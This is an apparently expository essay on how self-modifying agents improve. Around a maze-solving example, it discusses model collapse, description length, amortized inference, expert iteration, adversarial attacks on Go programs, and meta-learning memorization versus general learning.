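If α is zero, each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's output. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A successor that fits the sample closely will treat the event as impossible, and no later generation can recover it. Zenil concludes that diversity falls on average until the model produces only a narrow range of outputs. If α instead shrinks towards zero, nothing corrects the model's drift from the truth, and small errors accumulate as in a random walk. Zenil also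 cites the data-processing inequality, which implies that a successor that learns about the world only through its predecessor cannot have more information about the world than its predecessor had.

Zenil's qualifications narrow the result considerably. If the share of fresh data stays above zero and the model can represent any distribution, the loop converges on the truth. Zenil also exempts systems whose ground truth is part of "a formal, executable environment", such as AlphaZero, where the rules determine who has won. Without such an environment, a learned judge can degrade along with the model, and a model can learn to exploit a crude fixed check. Zenil also accepts that a system does more than imitate a distribution if it tests its self-generated data against independent evidence.

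The exemption matters for self-modifying agents because many of them work with compilers, proof checkers or games. Unlike the loop in Zenil's theorem, the maze agent can filter its own output. It can generate thousands of candidate routes and keep those that reach the exit, using only the map to check them. Training on those routes could make the agent faster without new data from outside.

Other researchers accept part of the argument. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) considers models that write their own questions and answers, and also concludes that such a loop cannot add information on its own. Its remedy includes a phase that selects examples from outside the loop. Zhang and colleagues regard collapse as a loss of information in the training data, which would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Finzi and colleagues do not dispute the data-processing inequality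 but point out that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A real model has not worked out everything that follows from its information, so it can improve by working out more. The inequality therefore limits what a closed loop can discover about the world, but not how quickly or how well it can use the information it has.

### Separating structure from stored instances

A standard way to separate the two is the minimum description length principle. It says that the best explanation H of some data is the one that minimizes

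L(H) + L(data given H)

The first part is the length of the explanation, H, and the second is the length of whatever H leaves out. A pattern that holds across many instances takes less space to state once in H than to repeat for each instance, while a detail of a single instance takes the same space in either part.

Suppose the data are the routes and the reader already has the maps. A table needs 80 bits per maze. A planner takes 4,000 bits however many mazes there are, because the reader can run it to get the routes. The planner is shorter only when there are more than 50 mazes. An explanation can also fall between the two. For example, if the maker always puts the exit in the east wall, a 500-bit program that uses this regularity might reduce each route to 60 bits.

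| Number of mazes | Route table | East-exit rule plus details | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 bits | 1,100 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 25 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 50 | 4,000 bits | 3,500 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 100 | 8,000 bits | 6,500 bits | 4,000 bits |

With ten mazes, the criterion favours storing a table of routes. Between 25 and 58 mazes it favours the east-exit rule, which is a fact about the maker, and above 58 it favours the general planner. Trained networks show a comparable switch as their training tasks become more varied. The rate at which the stored information grows is more revealing than its total size. Each additional maze adds 80 bits to the table, 60 to the east-exit rule and none to the planner. If what an agent adds to itself keeps growing in proportion to the number of practice tasks, it is probably storing instances. A neural network's capacity to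 store instances depends on how many bits each weight can hold.

These figures assume unlimited time. Under the ten-second limit, a successor with the original 4,000-bit planner needs stored routes for 30 of the 100 mazes. The routes take 2,400 bits and marking which mazes they belong to takes about 85, for a total of 6,485 bits including the planner. Suppose the better planner is longer, at 4,500 bits, but solves 90 mazes in time. The ten remaining routes take 800 bits and marking them takes about 44, for a total of 5,344. The better planner therefore ranks higher under the criterion despite being the longer program, because its extra 500 bits replace 20 stored routes.

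### Limits of the criterion

A tester who finds a short program for a table has shown that the table has structure, but failing to find one proves little, because description length is incomputable. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's description length exceeds it. On typical machines, this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Ordinary compression software is a poor substitute for a search for programs, because it might find no pattern in 8,000 bits of routes that a 4,000-bit planner generates. Zenil makes the same criticism of LZW, a common compression method that looks for repeated strings rather than programs.

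The break-even point also depends on the reference machine. If the machine has a built-in maze solver that takes 200 bits to call, the planner is already shorter at three mazes. An agent that can call a large software library or a well-trained model is in the same position, so its additions can be very short without containing any new method.

A short program may still work only on a narrow range of problems. Suppose all 100 practice mazes are spirals that an agent can solve by turning left at every corner. A 300-bit program that does this is much shorter than the planner and explains the data better, but it may fail at the first fork in an ordinary maze. In Zenil's experiments, a statistical compression method predicted the next bit of a sequence better than a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but extrapolated no better than the transformer beyond the range of the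 training data.

Epiplexity has the same weakness, because a model can extract a great deal of structure that has no bearing on the next task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training, the models given the position first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is some evidence that more structure leads to better transfer, but the researchers stress that better transfer is not guaranteed.

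## Storing the results of computation: amortized inference

The maze agent's planner works out every route afresh, while its table stores routes for 100 particular mazes. A third option is to train a function, usually a neural network, that takes any map and outputs a route. Training requires many solved mazes and a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards requires almost none. Statisticians call this amortized inference because it spreads the initial computation over many later answers, as an accountant spreads the price of a machine over its working life. Unlike the table, the function produces routes for mazes outside its training set, although some of them may run into a wall.

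### The amortization gap

The method comes from the problem of inferring hidden causes. Let x be an observation, such as a photograph, and z the causes behind it, such as the objects and the lighting. A model p(x, z) gives the probability of each combination. The task is to find the posterior, p(z | x), which is the probability of each possible cause given the photograph. Computing it exactly is usually too expensive. Variational inference instead searches a family of simpler distributions for the q that maximizes

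L[q] = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)]

E_q is an average over causes drawn from q. L[q] cannot exceed log p(x), and the shortfall measures how far q is from the true posterior, so a higher L means a better q. Amortized inference trains a network to output a good q for any x, so the search doesn't have to start again for every photograph. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average of L over a training set.

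Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the remaining error into two parts:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

Here q is the distribution the network outputs for x, and q* is the best distribution in the family for that x. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which arises when the family is too simple to contain the true posterior. The second is the amortization gap, the accuracy lost by using the network's immediate output instead of optimizing q for that x.

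They measured both gaps in networks that learn to encode and reconstruct images. On handwritten digits the gaps were almost equal, at 1.43 and 1.34 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On simplified colour photographs, which are harder, the approximation gap was 14.75 nats and the amortization gap was 37.47, so most of the error came from amortization.

These figures are for training images. In a further test on pictures of clothing, the approximation gap was about the same on new images as on training images, but the network that supplied the instant answers had overfitted. A larger network gave answers closer to the optimum on training images, but overfitted so much that Cremer and colleagues considered it unsuitable for new ones. The increase in the amortization gap from training images to new ones thus measures task fitting, because optimizing each case separately works about equally well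 on both.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) proposes limiting the network's capacity for this reason. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes another remedy, which is to start from the network's answer and refine it for each case. An overfitted network does little harm if speed does not matter, because one can ignore it and optimize from scratch. Some meta-learning systems amortize learning itself by training a network on many learning problems.

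### Reusing parts of earlier answers

An ordinary inference algorithm has no memory, so answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different questions. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argue that people do not reason this way. Their example is a blotchy picture of a dalmatian, which most people struggle to make out at first but recognize instantly afterward. Exact repeats are rare, so a useful cache has to store the parts of computations that several questions share.

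They tested this by asking 146 people about an imaginary chain of command whose officers an enemy was trying to bribe. Each officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. The small question was about a middle-ranking officer, given what two subordinates had done. The larger question was about the general, given the same kind of evidence and the conduct of one more officer, so the answer to the small question could serve as a step in the larger one. People's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.28 when they saw the small question first, and no significant correlation when they saw it second. In a second, timed experiment, people who had seen the small question first also gained more speed on the larger one.

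The correlation is weak, but the order effect is what we would expect if stored answers are reused. The effect also suggests a drawback of reuse, since an error in a stored answer carries over into every later answer that uses it.

Gershman and Goodman also consider what is worth storing. Storing a complex inference saves more time than storing a simple one but takes more memory. It is wasteful if the agent can assemble the inference from parts it already has, and the agent should store frequent inferences before rare ones. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, had already built algorithms that learn such parts in advance and combine them to answer a wide range of questions. With such a cache, an agent can answer new questions that break down into familiar parts.

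### Expert iteration

Amortized inference needs a supply of solved problems, and an agent can produce its own. It searches slowly for good answers, trains a neural network to imitate them, and uses the network to search better. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The expert is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations from one position, explores promising moves more often, and picks the move it has explored most. The network, called the apprentice, picks a move without looking ahead.

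In each round, the apprentice first plays against itself to generate positions. The expert then searches from each of them, and a new apprentice learns to reproduce how the expert divided its simulations among the moves. This teaches it which choices were close as well as which move came out on top. Finally, the new apprentice becomes part of the expert. When the search considers move a in position s, it adds a bonus to the move's score:

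w × π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

π is the apprentice's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has already tried it, and w is a constant. After 99 tries the bonus has shrunk to 1% of its initial size. The network's stored judgement therefore has most influence on where the search looks first, and the search can overrule it as evidence accumulates.

After training on about 400,000 positions, the apprentice network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the plain search it had imitated. A search guided by this network beat the plain search in 97% of games, while doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. After further rounds, apprentices playing without search comfortably outperformed the searching experts of earlier rounds. The agent had no outside knowledge of Hex beyond the rules.

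### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same method independently for the game of Go, on a far larger scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program called AlphaGo Zero, whose network outputs two things for each position: move probabilities, p, and a value, v, which estimates who will win. The search uses p to choose which moves to examine and v to judge the positions it reaches, so it need not play every game to the end. It returns improved move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides of a game this way, records the result, z, as +1 or −1, and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

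(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value to predict the winner. The second trains the network's move probabilities to match those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Its network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search when it beat the European champion in 2015. The judgement stored in the network was enough for very strong play, but the remaining 2,130 points depended on new computation at every move.

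AlphaZero is a more general version of the program that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a world-champion program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it used stored judgement for some of what Stockfish did by search.

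These networks improve by caching the results of earlier searches, but what they learn also applies to positions outside their training data. At around 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games contain about a billion positions, while Go has roughly 10^172. After the opening, nearly every position in a new game is absent from the training data, so the network's skill is a capability gain across the positions of Go. The gain does not extend to other games, and the researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each one. The training algorithm did carry over, but the researchers had written it and the program never changed it.

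### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Even within Go, this kind of cache has gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and learns in the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this attack and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

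The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

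More searching helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. A likely reason is that the search depends on the network's stored judgement to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the results. If that judgement is badly wrong about rings, the search may examine other moves instead.

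### Repairs that fit the known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

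Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair over a longer period and tried two others. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer to find out whether the network's design was to blame. When the programs searched 65,536 positions per move, newly trained attackers won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, 42% against the defender from the nine rounds and 78% against the transformer. All three attackers used rings. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

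The repairs made attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. However, each defender learned to handle the rings it had met without learning a rule that covered the next variation. Human players find the variations much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The defence therefore shows the same pattern as task fitting, even though the program's overall play reflects a real capability gain.

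The transformer's failure rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. If so, the agent's own practice limits its cache, which matters for any agent that generates its own training problems.

### Rules that cost more than they save

A cache can also make an agent worse by taking too long to consult, even when its answers are correct. Researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s in systems that stored rules instead of network weights.

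John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar, an agent architecture that acts by applying if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar searches for an answer. A mechanism called chunking then traces which facts the answer depended on, replaces particular objects with variables, and stores the result as a new rule. The next time those facts hold, Soar applies the rule instead of searching. How widely the rule applies depends on how general the reasoning behind it was. For example, if Soar worked out that one corridor was a dead end because it had walls on three sides, the new rule would cover every such corridor.

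PRODIGY, a planning system from the same period, used a related method called explanation-based learning. Its rules follow from what the system already knows, so their benefit lies in guiding its search. But the system has to test whether a rule applies before using it, and it pays for the test even when the answer is no. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the resulting condition: the total benefit of applying stored knowledge must exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, describes a version of PRODIGY that evaluates this balance for the rules it learns:

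utility = average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies − average cost of testing it

Suppose the maze agent stores 100 rules about patterns of walls. Testing each rule takes 0.05 seconds, so testing all of them takes 5 seconds per maze. A rule that applies saves 6 seconds. If each rule applies to one practice maze in 100, the rules save an average of 6 seconds per practice maze, which is more than the testing takes. If they apply half as often on new mazes, they save only 3 seconds, and the agent would be faster without them. A table of whole mazes avoids most of the testing because the agent can look up one exact entry.

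The value of a stored rule depends on which problems the agent faces next. In *Measuring Utility and the Design of Provably Good EBL Algorithms*, Subramanian and Hunter therefore estimate that value relative to a given distribution of problems. An agent that estimates the value only from its practice problems can keep rules that slow it down on other problems.

### Direct and amortized optimization

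Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, turns the contrast between computing and caching into a general distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer searches for the best response to each situation as it arises. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a set of solved situations and then applies it:

direct: for each situation s, find the action a that minimizes loss(a, s)

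amortized: find the weights φ that minimize the average error of f_φ(s) over the solved situations

Even with unlimited computing, the direct optimizer would find the best action, while the amortized one would perfectly model the solutions in its training data, which might not include the best action. Millidge infers that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortized one will tend to stay close to it. Amortized systems would then be less likely to make sudden jumps in capability from little data, and so probably safer. In theory, one could even characterize their behaviour in unfamiliar situations before deployment.

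The Go results are a reason not to rely on that last claim in practice. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before their attack. One reader of Millidge's post similarly suggests that measurements on familiar data may not reveal how a system will fail on unfamiliar data.

Expert iteration makes it harder to treat direct and amortized optimizers as separate kinds of system. As another reader points out, extra computation can produce more training data, so an amortized system can learn whatever a direct optimizer would have found, including solutions nobody wanted. Millidge accepts that most working search systems also use learned shortcuts, and expects advanced AI to combine the two. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a follow-up post by another writer, treats direct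 and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum.

A trained network might also search internally. Millidge considers this possible but difficult, because a network passes each input through a fixed number of layers. Critics reply that nobody knows what kind of network a search requires, and that a language model can work in steps by reading its own earlier output. Language models that reason at length before answering now do this routinely, so describing their training as amortized does not establish how they reach an answer.

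Self-modifying agents raise a further difficulty, which the same discussion covers as the question of how to classify writing a program to solve a problem. The maze agent's better planner is a stored result, since the agent worked it out overnight and need not do so again, but the planner still runs a new search in every maze. The agent has stored a method rather than answers, and a stored method can generalize much further than stored routes.

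### When the cache has no good answer

An agent that relies on a cache needs a way to detect when the cache has failed and another way to find an answer. The maze agent has both. It can trace a network's proposed route on the map almost instantly and call the planner if the route hits a wall. A Go program has no equally fast check, because proving that a position is won can require examining far too many continuations. KataGo's confidence could not serve as that check, because it stayed high until the ring was almost lost.

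Sometimes it is better to compute each answer directly than to rely on stored results. In *Search for Concepts*, Reddy, Guerrero and Mitra (2022) separated images into objects by searching directly for the best decomposition of each image, because amortized inference does not generalize beyond its training data on this task.

Suppose that the maze agent considers four successors, each of which solves all 100 old mazes. Two store a table of routes, and two store a network that also gives a correct route for 60 of 100 new mazes. One of each pair deletes the planner to save memory. If the mazes that defeat the network are no harder than average for the planner, the planner solves 28 of the remaining 40:

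| Successor | Old mazes solved | New mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Route table only | 100 | 0 |
| Route table and planner | 100 | 70 |
| Network only | 100 | 60 |
| Network and planner | 100 | 88 |

The network's routes might all fail on much larger mazes. The two successors with a planner would then solve only the mazes the planner could solve in ten seconds, and the other two would solve none. Scores on the old mazes therefore don't show how well a cache works beyond the cases used to build it, or whether the agent can still compute when the cache fails. To find out, a tester has to change the problem, for instance by moving the exit in a familiar maze.

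## When meta-learning yields a learning method and when it memorizes its training tasks

So far the maze agent has had a map of every maze. Without one it has to explore, and practice in many mazes could make it better at exploring. It might learn to mark the corridors it has already tried. Meta-learning aims at this kind of improvement, training a system on many tasks so that it learns a procedure for learning new ones. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that an agent trained in one maze learns only the way through it, while an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a strategy for exploring new ones. Between those extremes, an agent can practise in many mazes and still learn only their solutions.

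### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-learning has an inner loop, in which the system learns a single task, and an outer loop, which changes how the system learns. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, write the objective for learning to classify like this:

J(θ) = E_D [ Σⱼ loss( f_θ(D_<j, xⱼ), yⱼ ) ]

A task D consists of inputs x and their correct answers y. In the inner loop, the network f receives the first j − 1 examples with their answers (D_<j) and predicts the answer for the next input, xⱼ. The outer loop adjusts the weights θ to reduce the total error, averaged over many tasks. Early mistakes count too, so a network that learns each task quickly has a lower total error.

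In this design the weights stay fixed during a task, and the network keeps what it learns about the task in its working memory. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Other designs also update some weights in the inner loop.

A self-modifying agent's inner loop is its work on one task, where it tries things out and takes notes. The outer loop is the improver, which might change the agent's search method, its rules for taking notes or the way it updates its weights. Srikanth and colleagues' system, AIDE², has the same two loops.

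### Learners that ignore the new task

The objective asks only for low error, which a system can sometimes achieve without learning anything during a task. Suppose every training maze has walls of its own colour. The agent can then store one route per colour and never explore, and it will have no method when it enters a maze with walls of a new colour. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorization problem. It can arise whenever a single function solves all the training tasks, because the input alone reveals which task it belongs to. They define complete memorization as

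I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

I is mutual information, ŷ is the system's prediction and D is the set of examples from the new task. The equation means that, given the input and the stored weights, the examples don't affect the prediction. This is a problem when the correct answer depends on the examples.

An ordinary held-out test can miss memorization, because a system that has memorized its training tasks may still do well on new inputs from those tasks. It fails only on new tasks, so a tester has to hold out whole tasks.

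Yin and colleagues trained networks to report how far an object in a picture was rotated from its reference position. Each object had its own reference position, so for a new object the network had to infer it from a few labelled pictures. With only 50 training objects, a network could instead memorize all the reference positions. The researchers tried two standard methods. MAML learns starting weights that a little further training can adapt to each task, and CNP summarizes a task's examples and passes the summary to a predictor. Both did badly on 15 new objects. Runs that memorized had lower training error than runs that learned to adapt, so an improver that selected runs by training score would have kept the ones that memorized.

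Their remedy is to charge for stored information:

minimize: prediction error + β × KL( q(θ) ‖ r(θ) )

Here q is the learned distribution over the weights, r is a fixed reference distribution, and the KL term measures how far apart they are. This term limits how much the weights can store about the training tasks. It does not apply to the weights that process the new task's examples, so the network can use those examples freely. The network memorizes if β is too small and cannot store enough to do the task if β is too large.

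| Test on new tasks | Standard method | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotation, MAML (squared error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Object rotation, CNP (squared error) | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Handwritten characters, MAML (accuracy, chance is 5%) | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Photographs, MAML (accuracy, chance is 20%) | 26.3% | 43.6% |

Weight decay, a common method that keeps all the weights small, reduced the CNP error only to 6.86. On the photographs, choosing the label of the most similar example scored 41.1%, so the penalty fixed a failure there without producing a learner much better than this baseline.

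In the two classification tests, Yin and colleagues deliberately gave each class the same label in every task. Researchers usually shuffle the labels between tasks, which forces the network to use the examples, much as repainting the mazes at random would force the agent to explore. But shuffling isn't always possible. In a system that recommends drugs, for example, each patient is a task, and nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random.

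Yin and colleagues also prove a bound for MAML with the penalty. With n training tasks and K test examples per task, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new tasks ≤ average error on training tasks + (1/√(2(K−1)) + 1/√(2(n−1))) × √(KL + log(n(K+1)/δ))

With 50 tasks, the fraction containing n is about 0.10, no matter how many examples each task has. Collecting more data on the same tasks therefore cannot remove this part of the error allowance, which also grows with the amount of information in the weights.

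### Bayesian inference over the training tasks

Repainting the walls removes the colour clue. But if the same 100 layouts keep coming back, the agent can take another shortcut by exploring just enough to recognize the layout and then following a stored route. Seven yes-or-no observations could single out one maze in 100. Ortega and colleagues explain why ideal meta-training leads to this strategy.

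Let P(h) be the frequency of task h in training, and P(τ | h) the probability that the task produces a sequence of observations τ. The outer loop looks for the predictor π with the lowest average loss:

Σ_h P(h) Σ_τ P(τ | h) × (−log π(τ))

Summing over the tasks first gives −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) is the overall probability of the sequence. This is smallest when π(τ) equals P(τ). The best prediction of the next observation is therefore

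π(next | past) = Σ_h P(h | past) × P(next | h, past)

This is Bayesian inference, in which each training task is weighted by its probability given the evidence so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the training data already follow it. This is also amortized inference.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 14 problems with known optimal solutions. Ten involved predicting random sequences, and four involved choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal Bayesian agents. Translating the internal states of one kind of agent into those of the other also produced similar outputs, which suggests that the two perform similar computations. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025)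 notes that the result generally requires a network that can represent the optimal predictor and training that fully converges.

An ideal learner of this kind is general only within its prior, the set of tasks that it treats as possible. Suppose an agent trains on just two coins, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time. Given a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it will conclude that it has the 70% coin, and after 1,000 tosses it will still put the chance of heads at 70%. An agent trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, would predict heads with probability (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2) and soon come close to 90%. Both agents are optimal for the tasks they trained on.

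### How many tasks it takes

By this reasoning, an agent trained on any finite set of tasks should learn only to recognize those tasks. Real networks sometimes fall short of this ideal and generalize better as a result.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a problem for which they could calculate both the memorizing and the general solution. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x of eight random numbers and an answer y = w·x + noise, and has to predict the answers. The researchers drew M lists at random, trained a transformer on those alone, and tested it on new lists. They compared its predictions with two formulas for estimating w:

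memorizing: ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

general: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The memorizing formula averages the M stored lists, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The general formula, ridge regression, calculates an answer from the examples (collected in X and y) and the noise level σ². It is optimal for lists drawn from the whole distribution.

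With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memorizing formula and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the general formula, ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵), training on more examples of each task made the network more like the memorizer. Above the threshold, more examples made it more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. At 32,768 tasks, the network had seen each task about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorize. It also outperformed a memorizer that the researchers had blurred by the best possible amount, so it was not just storing the tasks imprecisely.

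The threshold roughly doubled each time the lists doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of possible tasks, which is exponential in length. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar change with images. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and labels differently for each task. When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them and gained nothing from examples. With more, it used the examples to recognize which training task it faced, but could not learn new ones. With at least 8,192 (2¹³), it learned new tasks from their examples, even with other kinds of image. The table compares its accuracy on the 100th image, after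 99 labelled ones, with that of a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same 99. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Images | Meta-trained transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, newly scrambled | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Small colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The scores in the last two rows are low partly because these images are hard to learn from 99 examples. Gradient descent did even worse on them.

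The two studies seem to conflict on model size. Kirsch and colleagues found that general learning appeared only when the model was large enough, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that adding capacity to a small model raised the number of tasks required for it. Both findings could be right if a network needs some minimum size to carry out a general method and any further capacity makes memorizing easier.

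### Why a general method can appear and then fade

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these changes as a competition between fit and simplicity. For a network trained for N steps on D tasks, they write

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is the training loss that memorizing saves compared with the general method. ΔK^β stands for the extra complexity of memorizing, estimated with compression software, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. The trade-off resembles the break-even between a route table and a planner, except that it also depends on the amount of training. Early in training, the extra complexity outweighs the saving in loss, and the network uses the simpler, general method. The saving counts for more as training continues, and the network may switch to memorizing. More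 tasks make memorizing more complex, which delays the switch.

With only those three constants, fitted to a subset of the training conditions, the formula predicted transformers' behaviour very closely in three kinds of problem. It also fits the finding that wider networks memorize more, since the fitted complexity penalty fell as width increased. However, all three kinds of problem allow only two serious strategies, and Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with the network's behaviour only on sequences from the training tasks.

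They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when training continues with very many tasks. They found that networks estimating the mix of colours in an urn drifted slowly towards memorizing, even when the tasks were highly diverse. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift in their regression problem, even when they trained a small model four times as long. On the first account, crossing the diversity threshold only delays memorizing, though the delay could be endless if memorizing and generalizing lead to nearly the same predictions.

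*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them by distinguishing two thresholds. Above one, the general method forms sooner than the memorizing one, which takes longer to form as the number of tasks grows. Above the other, the network probably lacks the capacity to store and retrieve all its training tasks, so longer training would not make it memorize them. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) calculates the delay for simple artificial documents. A model that learns the particular topics in its training data has an excess loss of about

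DK / (2NT)

for D topics, K words in the vocabulary and N documents of T words each. Ten times as many topics therefore require ten times as much text for the same accuracy, and a general solution has longer to prevail in the meantime.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that a model's strategy may change later even if it looks stable. An agent that keeps practising on a fixed set of tasks should take this possibility seriously, because a successor that did well on new tasks last month may have lost that ability through further training on the old ones.

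### Learning rules that transfer to new environments

The strongest evidence that an outer loop can produce a widely useful method comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Researchers normally write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with a neural network. Many agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusted the shared rule to make them learn better. The researchers then froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch.

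The first learning rule, Disco57, was discovered on 57 Atari games and also worked in two collections of games not used to discover it, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding these collections to the training environments produced a second rule, Disco103, which was tested on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. The rules performed well in environments with quite different observations and actions, and they improved as the number and variety of training environments grew.

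Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested Disco103 independently with small networks and a short training budget. Two of the tasks are outside the 103 games:

| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a jointed pendulum | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −185 | 94 | 188 |

On the pendulum task, Disco103 closed about 96% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, a well-known algorithm designed by people. On the spacecraft task, it closed about 75%. It had clearly learned something that transfers, but it did not beat DQN on either task. It did beat DQN on two of four Atari games, but these games are weaker evidence of transfer because earlier versions of Disco103 were trained on them, though with images as input instead of the console's memory.

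*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) also reports mixed results in small test environments. Disco103 scored 0.94 against DQN's 0.77 in a continuous ball-catching game, but 0.73 against 0.96 in a tracking task. In another test, Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared once both could store the same amount of past experience.

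### How many environments a self-modifying agent needs

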